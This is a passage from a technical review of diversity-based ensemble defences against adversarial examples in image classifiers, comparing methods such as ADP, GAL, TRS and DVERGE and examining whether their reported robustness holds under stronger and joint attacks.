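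Real loss surfaces seem to have ripples of this kind. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes poor transfer partly to local oscillation of the loss, which adds noise to the gradient at any one point. In a test on 5,000 images, averaging the source network's gradient over points near each image raised its cosine with the target network's gradient. In the made-up example, averaging away A's ripple would raise the cosine from 0.04 to 0.2, and removing both ripples would raise it to 1.

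Near-orthogonal gradients did not stop joint attacks either. Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks at once, changing the images by about 17 brightness levels, less than in the single-network attacks. All four networks misclassified every image, and the fifth, which the attack had not used, classified at most 6% correctly.

The networks agreed much less about the wrong class. When an attack along VGG-16's gradient fooled two networks, they predicted the same wrong class only 13% to 35% of the time. Attacks that pushed one network towards a chosen class produced that class in another network at most 4% of the time. This disagreement would help an ensemble that answers only when its members agree, though less against a joint attack. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks jointly with changes of about 30 brightness levels, the fifth network predicted the chosen class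 for 11% to 46% of the images.

### What the angle leaves out

In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) define an ensemble's adversarial diversity, the quantity the cosine is meant to approximate, as the average of the members' worst-case losses minus the worst-case loss of the averaged ensemble. Each worst case has its own perturbation within the budget. They prove that computing this diversity exactly is NP-hard, even for an ensemble of two ReLU networks.

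The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into a network. The inputs stand for the variables, a maximum stands for "or" and a minimum for "and", and ReLU networks can compute both. Guo and colleagues build two such networks whose average never exceeds zero, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is known in advance. The diversity then depends only on whether each network can reach its highest output, which it can do exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

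The difficulty lies in finding the worst perturbation, which is already NP-hard for a single network. This result concerns the hardest cases, and attacks such as PGD can estimate the losses in practice, but it helps explain why researchers rely on approximations.

If the members behave linearly within the budget, the diversity has a simple formula. For squared loss and an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, it is:

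ensemble's worst-case loss = members' average worst-case loss − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

Prediction diversity is the variance of the members' outputs on the unaltered input. Gradient diversity is ε² times the difference between the average squared length of the members' gradients and the squared length of their average gradient. Cross diversity is 2ε times a similar difference, with each gradient's length multiplied by the corresponding error on the unaltered input instead of squared. Prediction diversity therefore dominates when the budget ε is very small, and gradient diversity dominates when it is large. The angles between gradients affect these terms only by changing the length of the average gradient, and the terms also depend on the lengths of the members' gradients and on the errors.

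Guo and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of linear members that have the same cosine. The unaltered input (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0), and the correct output is 1. The ℓ2 budget is 2. The unequal pair is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂, and the balanced pair is approximately 1.23x₁ + 1.99x₂ and 1.23x₁ − 1.99x₂. The breakdown in the table follows from their formula.

| | Unequal pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
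| Cosine between gradients | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Members' worst-case losses | 8 and 40 | 24 and 24 |
| Average of those losses | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble's worst-case loss | 8 | 7.2 |

The balanced members both output 1.23 instead of 1, and this small error is what gives them some cross diversity. A difference of 10% is modest. With an ℓ∞ budget and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a similar example gives losses of 3.05 and 2.32. (The paper prints 2.37 for the second, the same figure as in its ℓ2 example, but its formulas give 2.32.)

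The choice of norm matters more. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the formula uses the gradients' ℓ1 norm, which the cosine does not determine. The gradients are orthogonal in both of the earlier two-member CIFAR-10 examples, but the gradient diversity is zero when the members use separate halves of the image and large when they use all the pixels in conflicting ways. This agrees with the earlier result that only the second pair gains any ℓ∞ protection.

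Gradients may easily be orthogonal by accident because they are nonzero at different pixels. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that ReLU leaves many zeros in the gradients, so many of the products in the cosine are zero. They switched to leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero, because they were concerned that a penalty cannot train a network through zero products. The same zeros would also lower the cosine between networks without giving any protection under ℓ∞.

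Guo and colleagues also trained 1 to 12 small convolutional networks separately to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, then attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. As they added networks, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, while the average cosine and the members' average loss stayed almost constant. They conclude that the average cosine is not enough to describe diversity. The curves only weakly support this, because linear geometry predicts the same pattern. At a constant cosine of 0.5, for example, the squared length of the average of unit-length gradients falls from 0.75 with two members to 0.54 with twelve. The average cosine could still help compare ensembles of the same size.

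Their own training method, AdvEOAP, works on the members' outputs instead of their gradients. During training, it attacks each member separately and applies Pang and colleagues' reward for near-orthogonal vectors of wrong-class probabilities to the members' outputs on the attacked images, not the clean ones. It also rewards an average prediction that is spread over many classes.

Guo and colleagues tested eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 47.9% for AdvEOAP, 42.2% for Pang and colleagues' method combined with adversarial training, and 0% for the gradient alignment loss. AdvEOAP uses adversarial training and the gradient alignment loss does not. This is a simpler explanation for the gap between them than the one Guo and colleagues give, which is that the loss measures diversity only by cosines. When they removed the diversity reward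 from AdvEOAP and kept the adversarial training, robust accuracy under a strong version of PGD fell only from 52.0% to 50.8%.

### Gradients change as the attacker moves

The cosine measures the angle between the gradients at the photograph, but the attacker moves away from the photograph. How quickly the angle can change depends on how smooth the members are. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by some distance changes its loss gradient by at most β times that distance. A linear model has a β of 0, while the tiny ripples in the example above have a β of 5,000.

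*TRS* (2021), named after its training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth, gives bounds on transfer that depend on both the cosine and β. The upper bound concerns attacks that push two models towards the same wrong class:

share of inputs on which the attack fools both ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class on any input. B is an upper bound on the length of the loss gradients, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, and it appears because any step the attacker takes makes at least that half-angle with one of them.

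The bound depends only weakly on the cosine. When S falls from 1 to 0, the expression in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71. If ξ₁ + ξ₂ is 0.2, ℓ is 10, εB is 2 and βε² is 1, the bound is 4.0% for parallel gradients and 3.6% for orthogonal ones. If βε² is 5 instead, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 12.6%. If the models are curved enough or the budget is large enough, the denominator is no longer positive and the theorem gives no bound.

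A matching lower bound guarantees a minimum amount of transfer when gradients are similar. It has the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is now the smallest cosine at any input. Its constants imply that, in practice, the bound can be positive only if that cosine is greater than 0.5, so it cannot explain why attacks transferred between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks. The bound shows that very similar gradients are enough for transfer, but not that they are necessary.

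The TRS training method penalises the absolute value of the cosine, so it aims for orthogonal gradients rather than opposing ones. The researchers worried that members with opposite gradients would contradict each other, but this choice gives up the larger protection that opposing gradients can give in theory. A second penalty shortens the members' gradients at the point near each image where they are longest. The researchers also tested weaker versions of the method on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in white-box tests with ℓ∞ budgets.

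| What the training penalised | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine, and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Cosine, and longest gradient near the image | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Reducing the cosine alone gave no protection against PGD, and did slightly worse than an ordinary boosted ensemble, which kept 2.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Attacks on one member also still often fooled another in ensembles trained with the gradient alignment loss, although that loss also lowers the cosine.

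Besides making the cosine trustworthy, the smoothness penalty shortens the gradients around an image, which moves each member's own boundary farther away, much as adversarial training does. The gain from 0.0% to 50.5% therefore comes partly from the members' individual robustness. The researchers found that both penalties mattered and that smoothness contributed slightly more.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, aim to reduce curvature directly. They build on an earlier theorem, which says that if the loss has to rise by c to fool a model and the gradient has length g, the shortest step that fools it is at least c/g − 2νc²/g³ long, where ν is the largest curvature of the loss at the image. With c and g both equal to 1, this lower bound is 1 for a linear model, 0.5 for a curvature of 0.25, and 0 for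 a curvature of 0.5.

Computing the full curvature of a network takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it by taking a small step in the direction of the gradient's signs and measuring how much the gradient changes. One penalty keeps this change small in every member, and another makes the changes in different members point in different directions. They trained three ResNet-18 networks together on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Robust accuracy was 17.2% with no penalty, 21.6% with only the diversity penalty, 60.0% with only the curvature penalty and 64.5% with both. Most of the gain came from the curvature penalty, and the diversity penalty added about four points with or without it.

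They also tested an older method that spreads the gradients themselves apart. It reached 13.2%, less than the ensemble with no penalty. On CIFAR-100 it also increased transfer between members at all three budgets they tried. At a budget of 0.01, attacks on one member fooled another 51% of the time on average, compared with 42% without a penalty and 22% with low-curvature training. (Their published figures are about twice as high because they add up the rates for the other two members.)

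The results were different on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At a budget of 0.01, spreading the gradients apart cut transfer from 30% to 20%, slightly better than the low-curvature method's 22%. At 0.04, however, transfer was 81% with spread gradients and 77% with no penalty. The advantage disappeared as the budget grew, as one would expect if the angle describes only the area close to the photograph.

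Smoothness can also help the attacker. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) studies how well attacks transfer from adversarially trained substitute models. Training with a small budget quickly makes a substitute smoother and only slightly reduces the similarity between its gradients and the target's, so attacks built on it transfer better. Training with a larger budget adds little smoothness while similarity keeps falling, so transfer gets worse. This would explain the earlier finding that transfer improves with a source network's robustness only up to a point. It also means that smoothing an ensemble's members without keeping their gradients apart could make attacks on one member more likely to fool the others.

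The angle still matters. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) argues that the cosine between gradients is by itself a significant cause of transfer, and optimises it directly to show this. That is exactly right in a linear model, but training can reduce the cosine at the photograph while leaving most of the overlap in place.

### Lowering the cosine without moving a boundary

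Gradient masking is the extreme case. Before members A and B had ripples, they were identical and their gradients had a cosine of 1. A training penalty on the cosine can push it down to 0.04 just by adding the ripples, which move neither boundary by more than 0.005 in the shared direction. This nearly satisfies the penalty, but every perturbation that goes clearly past one boundary still goes past the other. Learning different features is much harder and may reduce accuracy, so training may well add ripples instead.

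The cosine-only ensemble in the TRS experiments shows signs of this. It kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against PGD with half that budget. Since PGD's perturbations also fit within the larger budget, adversarial examples existed for every image, and the one-step attack failed on more than half. A single gradient step from the original image had become a poor way to find the decision boundary, and the penalty had measured the cosine at that same image.

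A multi-step attack can expose masking of this kind, but a second measurement based on the gradient at the photograph may not. Kariyappa and Qureshi checked their gradient alignment loss by counting orthogonal adversarial directions in five-member CIFAR-10 ensembles, using a version of Tramèr and colleagues' technique. At ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, they were less likely to find such directions in ensembles trained with the loss than in ordinary ones. This may not mean the overlap had shrunk, because the technique builds its directions around the gradient at the photograph, so ripples would reduce the count as well as the cosine. The transfer attacks in the same paper are better evidence, because they never use the target's gradients.

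## Does training members to differ make the ensemble more robust?

Since 2019, researchers have trained members to differ in their wrong answers, their gradients or the features they rely on, and have nearly always reported a more robust ensemble. The strength of this evidence depends on the attack used to test the ensemble. A transfer attack may fail simply because the substitute model is a poor match for the target. A white-box attacker can also run every transfer attack, so an ensemble's true robust accuracy can't be higher against white-box attacks than against transfer attacks. If a paper reports higher accuracy against its white-box attack, that attack has missed some adversarial examples.

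### Different wrong answers

Pang and colleagues call their method for diversifying the members' wrong-class probabilities adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. It measures how close the members' scaled lists are to orthogonal by the determinant of the table of their dot products. This number is the squared volume of the box that the lists span. It is 1 if the lists are orthogonal and 0 if any two coincide. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists. The members train together to minimise

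sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − α × entropy of the averaged prediction − β × log(determinant)

Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the determinant has no effect on the ideal solution. The determinant depends only on the directions of the members' lists of wrong-class probabilities, not on their sizes, so the cross-entropy can still shrink every wrong-class probability to zero. Entropy is highest when the averaged prediction is spread evenly over the classes, so adding the entropy term makes the members leave some probability on wrong classes, and which ones depends on the determinant. With α = 2, as in their experiments, the formula for the ideal solution gives each of three members a 59% probability on the right class of a CIFAR-10 image and about 14% on each of three wrong classes, with no wrong class shared between members.

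ADP made an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, which are small 20-layer image classifiers, more robust to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, robust accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. With a budget of 0.02, it rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. On unaltered images, each member became about a percentage point less accurate, but the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%.

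The entropy term alone produced most of this gain. With β set to 0, which removes the determinant, robust accuracy was 43.2% at the smaller budget and 26.8% at the larger. The entropy term thus accounts for about 20 of the 25 points gained at the smaller budget and 20 of the 24 at the larger. Pang and colleagues point out that this term leaves members free to choose different wrong classes, and that the diversity they measured was high even without the determinant. But the term also makes the ensemble less confident, and their experiment can't separate this effect from that of diversity.

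The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where ADP raised robust accuracy from 11.7% to 18.3% at a budget of 0.01. Pang and colleagues suggest that the wrong-class probabilities, spread over 99 classes, become too small to train on easily.

The attack was weak. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel could get from its original value to the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction.

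### Gradients that point apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi train on the average of the members' losses plus 0.5 times the gradient alignment loss, or GAL:

GAL = log Σ exp(cosine between the loss gradients of members a and b), summed over all pairs

The GAL formula is meant to approximate coherence. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so their exponentials don't differ much, and the sum behaves more like an average than a maximum. Of the two five-member ensembles compared earlier, one has a pair of near-copies and the other has equal cosines. Their coherence differs by a factor of ten, but GAL is 2.45 for the first and 2.40 for the second. In the first ensemble, only 22% of the penalty's gradient with respect to the cosines goes to the near-copies, the one pair that needs separating.

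The tests used only transfer attacks. The target and the substitute were separate ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, trained on the same data. The strongest attack on the GAL ensemble was a multi-step attack with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack.

| How the five members trained | Unaltered images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
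|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Adversarial examples from a fixed network | 87.9% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
| GAL and those adversarial examples | 84.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

GAL added 40 points at the usual budget of 0.03 but about five at three times that budget. Training on one-step adversarial examples made against a separate, already trained network did better at both budgets and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only one point, compared with five for GAL. Combining the two gave the most robust ensemble, so GAL contributed something that those adversarial examples did not.

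Training on noise may explain part of GAL's gain. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted the members' gradients to differ around each image as well as at the image itself, so they also trained the diverse ensembles on copies of the images with random noise added. They describe this step only for the diverse ensembles. Ford and colleagues closely link errors under random noise to the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so training on noise could make each member harder to fool even if the gradients stayed aligned. An ordinary ensemble trained on the same noise would have shown how much of the gain came from the noise.

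They also built an ensemble from four different architectures and attacked it using a substitute with the same mixture. With ordinary training, the mixed ensemble's accuracy under the momentum attack at 0.03 was 10.6%, almost the same as the 10.2% for five copies of one architecture. With GAL, it reached 42.4% and lost only 1.5 points on unaltered images.

Dabouei and colleagues tested white-box attacks and changed the penalty in two ways. GAL keeps rewarding members for lower cosines, although k members can't all have pairwise cosines below −1/(k − 1). Their penalty instead aims at that limit:

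diversity loss = average over pairs of (cosine + 1/(k − 1))²

For three members, the penalty on a pair is zero at a cosine of −0.5 and 0.25 at both 0 and −1. They report that GAL's unreachable target made training unstable. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of the error on unaltered images reached 5.3 points for GAL, compared with 0.7 for their own method.

The other change is the loss that evens out the lengths of the members' gradients. They measured its effect with DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Without this loss, the perturbation that fooled an ensemble of two fooled on average 58% of its members, and the shares for ensembles of three and four were 37% and 34%. So the attack changed the ensemble's answer by fooling an average of between one and two members, while the rest stayed right. Raising the weight on the equalising loss made the attack fool a larger share.

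Under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01, three ResNet-20 members trained this way kept 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.1% for three members with ordinary training, 36.9% with GAL and 49.2% with ADP. Two members trained with the new method kept 53.8%, more than three members trained with any of the other methods. On unaltered images, the new method's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 93.1% for ordinary training and 90.8% for GAL.

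These attacks again took ten steps of ε/10. Misleading gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is, so Dabouei and colleagues also measured accuracy under random noise, and their ensemble did better than the ordinary one. Random noise is a poor check for misleading gradients, because it mostly misses adversarial examples even when they are close to the input. A transfer attack on the whole ensemble, or a longer white-box attack, would have been more informative.

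### Saliency maps

*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth, 2022) uses a penalty of the same form as GAL, but with saliency maps in place of loss gradients. A member's saliency map is the gradient of its output for the right class, and it shows which pixels that output is most sensitive to.

The change may be smaller than it looks. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right class, so its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. Multiplying each of two vectors by a negative number leaves the cosine between them unchanged. The penalty is therefore identical to GAL if the saliency map uses the gradient of the probability, and differs only if it uses the gradient of the raw score before the softmax.

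They tested ensembles of three members on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with budgets up to 0.3, and combined their penalty with DVERGE, which trains members on one another's non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, 0.3 is ten times the usual budget, and no method kept more than 2.3% accuracy under white-box PGD. On MNIST at the same budget, the combination looked much stronger, with 54.7% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 10.6% for DVERGE alone and 2.9% for ordinary training.

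Their transfer results cast doubt on that figure. A momentum attack built on a substitute ensemble left the combination with 24.3% accuracy, while the white-box version of the same attack left it with 71.0%. An attacker who knows the parameters could also use the transferred examples, so the true robust accuracy is at most 24.3%. The transfer attack was also stronger than the white-box attack against the ensembles trained with GAL (22.3% accuracy against 38.9%) and with the saliency penalty alone (22.6% against 43.8%), but not against ensembles with ordinary training. A transfer attack that is stronger than its white-box version is a sign of gradient masking. The ten-step attacks may also have been too short.

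Training members to differ did reduce transfer between them. On Fashion-MNIST, members of an ordinary ensemble were 36% to 40% accurate on attacks against one another. Members trained with the saliency penalty were 54% to 61% accurate, and those trained with DVERGE were in about the same range.

### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, build on Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features. The method finds the faint patterns on which each member relies and trains the other members not to be misled by them:

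1. Train all the members in the ordinary way, so that they have useful features to start from.
2. For each pass through the training data, pick one of the network's 20 layers at random.
3. Draw a batch of images and pair each with an unrelated one, for example a truck with a frog.
4. For each member, alter the frog within a budget ε so that the member's activations at the chosen layer come as close as possible to those the truck produces. This takes ten gradient steps. To a person the picture still shows a frog, but that member will tend to call it a truck.
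5. Train each member for one step on the frogs altered to fool the other members, with the label "frog".
6. Repeat the last three steps for every batch.

Member i's loss is therefore its cross-entropy on the images altered to fool member j, summed over every other member j. A member that relies on the same truck patterns as member j will misclassify these images, which raises its loss. It can lower its loss by learning to ignore such patterns or by relying on other patterns, including fragile ones. Yang and colleagues stress that this second option distinguishes the method from adversarial training. No member trains on attacks against itself, so each can keep some non-robust features and the accuracy that comes with them.

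They first considered maximizing each member's loss on the altered frog with the label "truck". That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Teaching each member to label the altered frog "frog" instead avoids this.

They measured transfer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all three members classified correctly, using PGD with 50 steps, five random starts and a budget of 0.03. Of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE member, only 3% to 6% fooled another. For ADP, the figure was 60% to 70%. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members.

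Yang and colleagues then attacked the ensembles themselves, and trained ordinary, ADP and GAL ensembles of the same sizes for comparison. In the transfer test, they used three substitute ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. The substitutes had ordinary training in one version of the test, while in the other the attacker knew the defence and trained the substitutes with it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

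| Training and number of members | Unaltered images | Transfer, ordinary substitutes, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, substitutes with the same defence, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary, 8 | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| ADP, 8 | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
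| GAL, 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL, 8 | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

DVERGE did best under every attack in the table. But its accuracy under transfer attacks fell by half when the attacker's substitutes were trained the same way, and an attacker who knows the method can do this. ADP with eight members kept 2.5% accuracy in the white-box test and none under transfer attacks, a further sign that its gradients mislead attacks. Yang and colleagues noticed the same pattern at a budget of 0.02, where accuracy was 4.9% in the white-box test and 0.4% under transfer.

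The table also shows how much the attack's strength matters. For three ordinary ResNet-20 members at a budget of 0.01, ten-step PGD left about 23% accuracy in both Pang and colleagues' and Dabouei and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues used 50 larger steps, which left 1.1%. For three ADP members, the ten-step attack left about 49% and the 50-step attack left 9.3%. Some training details also differed, but an attack that leaves an undefended ensemble 23% accurate is a weak test. Yang and colleagues did not test Dabouei and colleagues' method.

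At a perturbation budget of 0.03, at most 6% of attacks transferred between members of the three-member DVERGE ensemble, but a white-box attack on the whole ensemble fooled it on 97.8% of images. Linear classifiers showed the same gap between low transfer and vulnerability to small joint perturbations, but this ensemble was trained specifically to lower transfer.

With eight members, white-box accuracy was 56.5% at a budget of 0.01, 26.3% at 0.02, 10.7% at 0.03, 2.8% at 0.04 and 0.5% at 0.05. Yang and colleagues had expected a fall like this, because their loss spreads the vulnerabilities among the members without removing them, and an attack with a larger budget can still exploit them.

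The accuracy of eight ordinary members fell to 2.8% at a budget of 0.01, and that of eight DVERGE members fell to the same 2.8% at 0.04, so diversity meant the attacker needed about four times the budget. With three members, the factor was a little over three. For linear members that use every pixel in conflicting ways, the ℓ∞ calculation gives a factor of 3.7 for eight members and 2 for three. The agreement for eight may be luck, but the required budget rose only a few times, as the geometry predicts, even though transfer had nearly vanished.

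### DVERGE with adversarial training

To get lasting white-box robustness, Yang and colleagues added each member's ordinary adversarial training loss to the DVERGE loss. They compared the resulting ensembles with ones that used adversarial training alone. The table gives the results for eight-member ensembles.

| Training | Unaltered images | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.07 |
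|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE alone | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training alone | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% | 9.6% |
| Both | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% | 3.1% |

The combination gained nearly six points on unaltered images and about two under transfer attacks, but lost eight under white-box attacks at the usual budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network of fixed size that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

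The balance between accuracy and robustness depends on how the two losses are weighted. Halving the weight on DVERGE's loss lowered accuracy on unaltered images and raised robustness at large budgets. The number of members also shifts the balance, because DVERGE's loss sums over all the other members and so grows with the ensemble. With three members, the combination gained 4.2 points on unaltered images and lost 4.1 in the white-box test at a budget of 0.03. At that budget, the combination only trades robustness for accuracy, which a developer could also do by weakening the adversarial training.

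### Random filters and other recent designs

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) apply the idea to a single large classifier. They freeze a network trained on ImageNet and put four small trainable filters in front of it. Each filter has two convolution layers and adds its output to the image, so it changes the image only slightly. The defence applies one randomly chosen filter to each input. Each member of the ensemble is one filter combined with the shared classifier.

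The training loss has four parts. One keeps every filter accurate on unaltered images. Another trains the filters on PGD attacks against the bare classifier. The other two penalise the squared cosine between different filters' gradients, measured once for the filter alone and once for the filter and classifier together. Because the cosine is squared, the penalty is smallest when the gradients are orthogonal, as in TRS.

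An attacker who knows the defence can estimate its average gradient by running it several times at each step and averaging the results, a technique called expectation over transformation. Guesmi and Shafique used five runs per step and 40 PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under this attack, a ResNet-v2 network kept 3.7% accuracy without the two separation terms and 53.8% with both. A vision transformer kept 8.5% without them and 56.7% with both. Adding the terms hardly changed the ResNet's accuracy on attacks that ignored the filters.

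This comparison is better controlled than most, because the filters, the classifier and the adversarial training were the same with and without the separation terms. But the gain depends on how well the attacker estimates the gradient. On the vision transformer, accuracy fell from 57.6% with five runs per step to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty, and had not levelled off. Five random draws from the four filters miss about one filter on average. The attacker could instead run each filter once, which gives the exact average gradient with less computation than five draws.

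Even the exact average may not be the best target, since Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack did much better by attacking the members in turn. Guesmi and Shafique did test transfer between filters. On ResNet-v2, attacks made against one filter left the others 58% to 66% accurate, down from 84.7% on unaltered images.

Several 2026 papers vary what the members learn from. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues) trains three student networks to imitate one teacher. The method divides the teacher's score for each class by a temperature before a student sees it, and a higher temperature flattens the score. The right class always gets the lowest temperature, and the method assigns the others to the wrong classes in a different random order for each student. The students therefore learn different second guesses, as in ADP, but can train separately with no joint penalty. Naseem and colleagues report lower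 attack success rates on three datasets under four gradient-based attacks, including PGD, and describe the results as competitive with ADP, GAL and Dabouei and colleagues' method. However, a common teacher could work against the aim of making the students differ, as it did in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' MNIST experiment.

*AdROD* (2026) generates object detectors for self-driving cars from random noise. The noise sets each detector's weights and a transformation of the camera image, so each detector learns to read a differently transformed image. Varying both the transformation and the weights lowered the attack success rate by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying only the weights, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

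*CEAR* (2026) trains the members to differ and smooths their decision boundaries at the same time. Transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60.1% against an earlier ensemble defence and 96.6% against a defence that adds random noise to a single model's input. Smoother boundaries make each member harder to fool, so we can't tell from this comparison how much diversity contributed. *Learning from Peers* lists further variations, including LAFED, which makes the members' internal representations less similar.

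### What caused the gain

Larger total size does not explain these results, because the main comparisons are between diverse and ordinary ensembles with the same number of members. Extra members also did little without special training. In Yang and colleagues' white-box test at 0.01, going from three members to eight raised accuracy from 1.1% to 2.8% for ordinary ensembles and from 37.4% to 56.5% for DVERGE. More members did not always help, however. With GAL, adding members raised white-box accuracy from 9.3% to 38.8% but lowered accuracy under transfer attacks from 39.8% to 21.7%.

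These experiments don't include a single network as large as the whole ensemble and trained with the same additions. ADP's entropy term, GAL's noisy images and DVERGE's altered images could all make a single network more robust on its own. If so, only part of the gain comes from lower overlap, and the results in most of the papers don't show how large that part is.

Yang and colleagues trained versions of DVERGE that always used the same layer when altering the images. Deep layers gave less transfer between members, but shallow layers gave a more robust ensemble. With a shallow layer, accuracy was 50.7% under transfer attacks at 0.03 and 39.3% under white-box attacks at 0.01, compared with 32.8% and 31.0% with the deepest block of layers. Training on shallow layers also made each member noticeably harder to fool on its own, and they credit DVERGE's results to both this and the reduced transfer.

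The budget for altering the training images had a similar effect. With three members and a training budget of 0.03, only 8% to 10% of attacks transferred between members, yet the ensemble had only 4.2% accuracy against transfer attacks from outside models. Raising the training budget to 0.07 lowered transfer between members by about five percentage points and raised accuracy against outside attacks to 53.2%. Such a small drop in transfer is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Members that train on larger perturbations probably also become less sensitive to perturbations in general.

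Overlap between members still matters. In one five-member ensemble trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled a particular other member, and 48% transferred in the reverse direction. The ensemble's white-box accuracy at an attack budget of 0.01 was 42.3%, down from 48.9% with a training budget of 0.05. Yang and colleagues suspect that the overlap and the lower accuracy are connected, but they did not work out why that pair stayed so alike.

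Diversity training reduced clean accuracy far less than adversarial training did. In Yang and colleagues' tests with three members, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 points with ADP, 2.6 with DVERGE and 5.6 with GAL, compared with 16.7 for adversarial training. The reduction in training time was much smaller. On one graphics card, an ordinary ensemble of three took 1 hour to train, ADP 2 hours, GAL 7.5, DVERGE 10.5 and adversarial training 11.5. DVERGE also needs more computation as the ensemble grows, because every member trains on images altered to fool each of the others, which makes 6 combinations per batch for three members and 56 for eight.

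## Does the gain hold when the attacker targets the whole ensemble?

DVERGE nearly stopped attacks from transferring between members, yet a joint attack with the same budget still fooled the ensemble on almost every image. A transfer test can miss points that fool both members, because it takes perturbations made for member A without regard to member B and counts how many also fool B. A joint attack searches for those shared points directly, and it needs only one per image.

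A transfer rate of 5% could mean that 5% of images have a perturbation that fools both members and the rest have none. It could also mean that every image has such perturbations, but an attack on A finds one only 5% of the time. If so, an attacker who ran 100 independent attacks on A for each image would fool both members on more than 99% of images without looking at B. An attacker who also follows B's gradient would need far fewer tries.

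Since 2017, several groups have re-tested published defences with attacks aimed at the ensemble's combined output, and have nearly always measured much lower robustness than originally reported.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They assumed the attacker knows the whole defence and searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that defeats it, on up to 100 test images per dataset.

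One of the defences that He et al. attacked was an ensemble of 21 MNIST classifiers. One classifier handles all ten digits, and each of the other 20 specialises in a subset of them. Every digit belongs to exactly ten of the subsets, so an attacker who wants a unanimous wrong answer has to make the general classifier and ten specialists choose the same wrong digit. Of the voting rules, unanimity most favours the argument that an ensemble is more robust when its members share fewer adversarial directions. The attack still succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation of 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single classifier.

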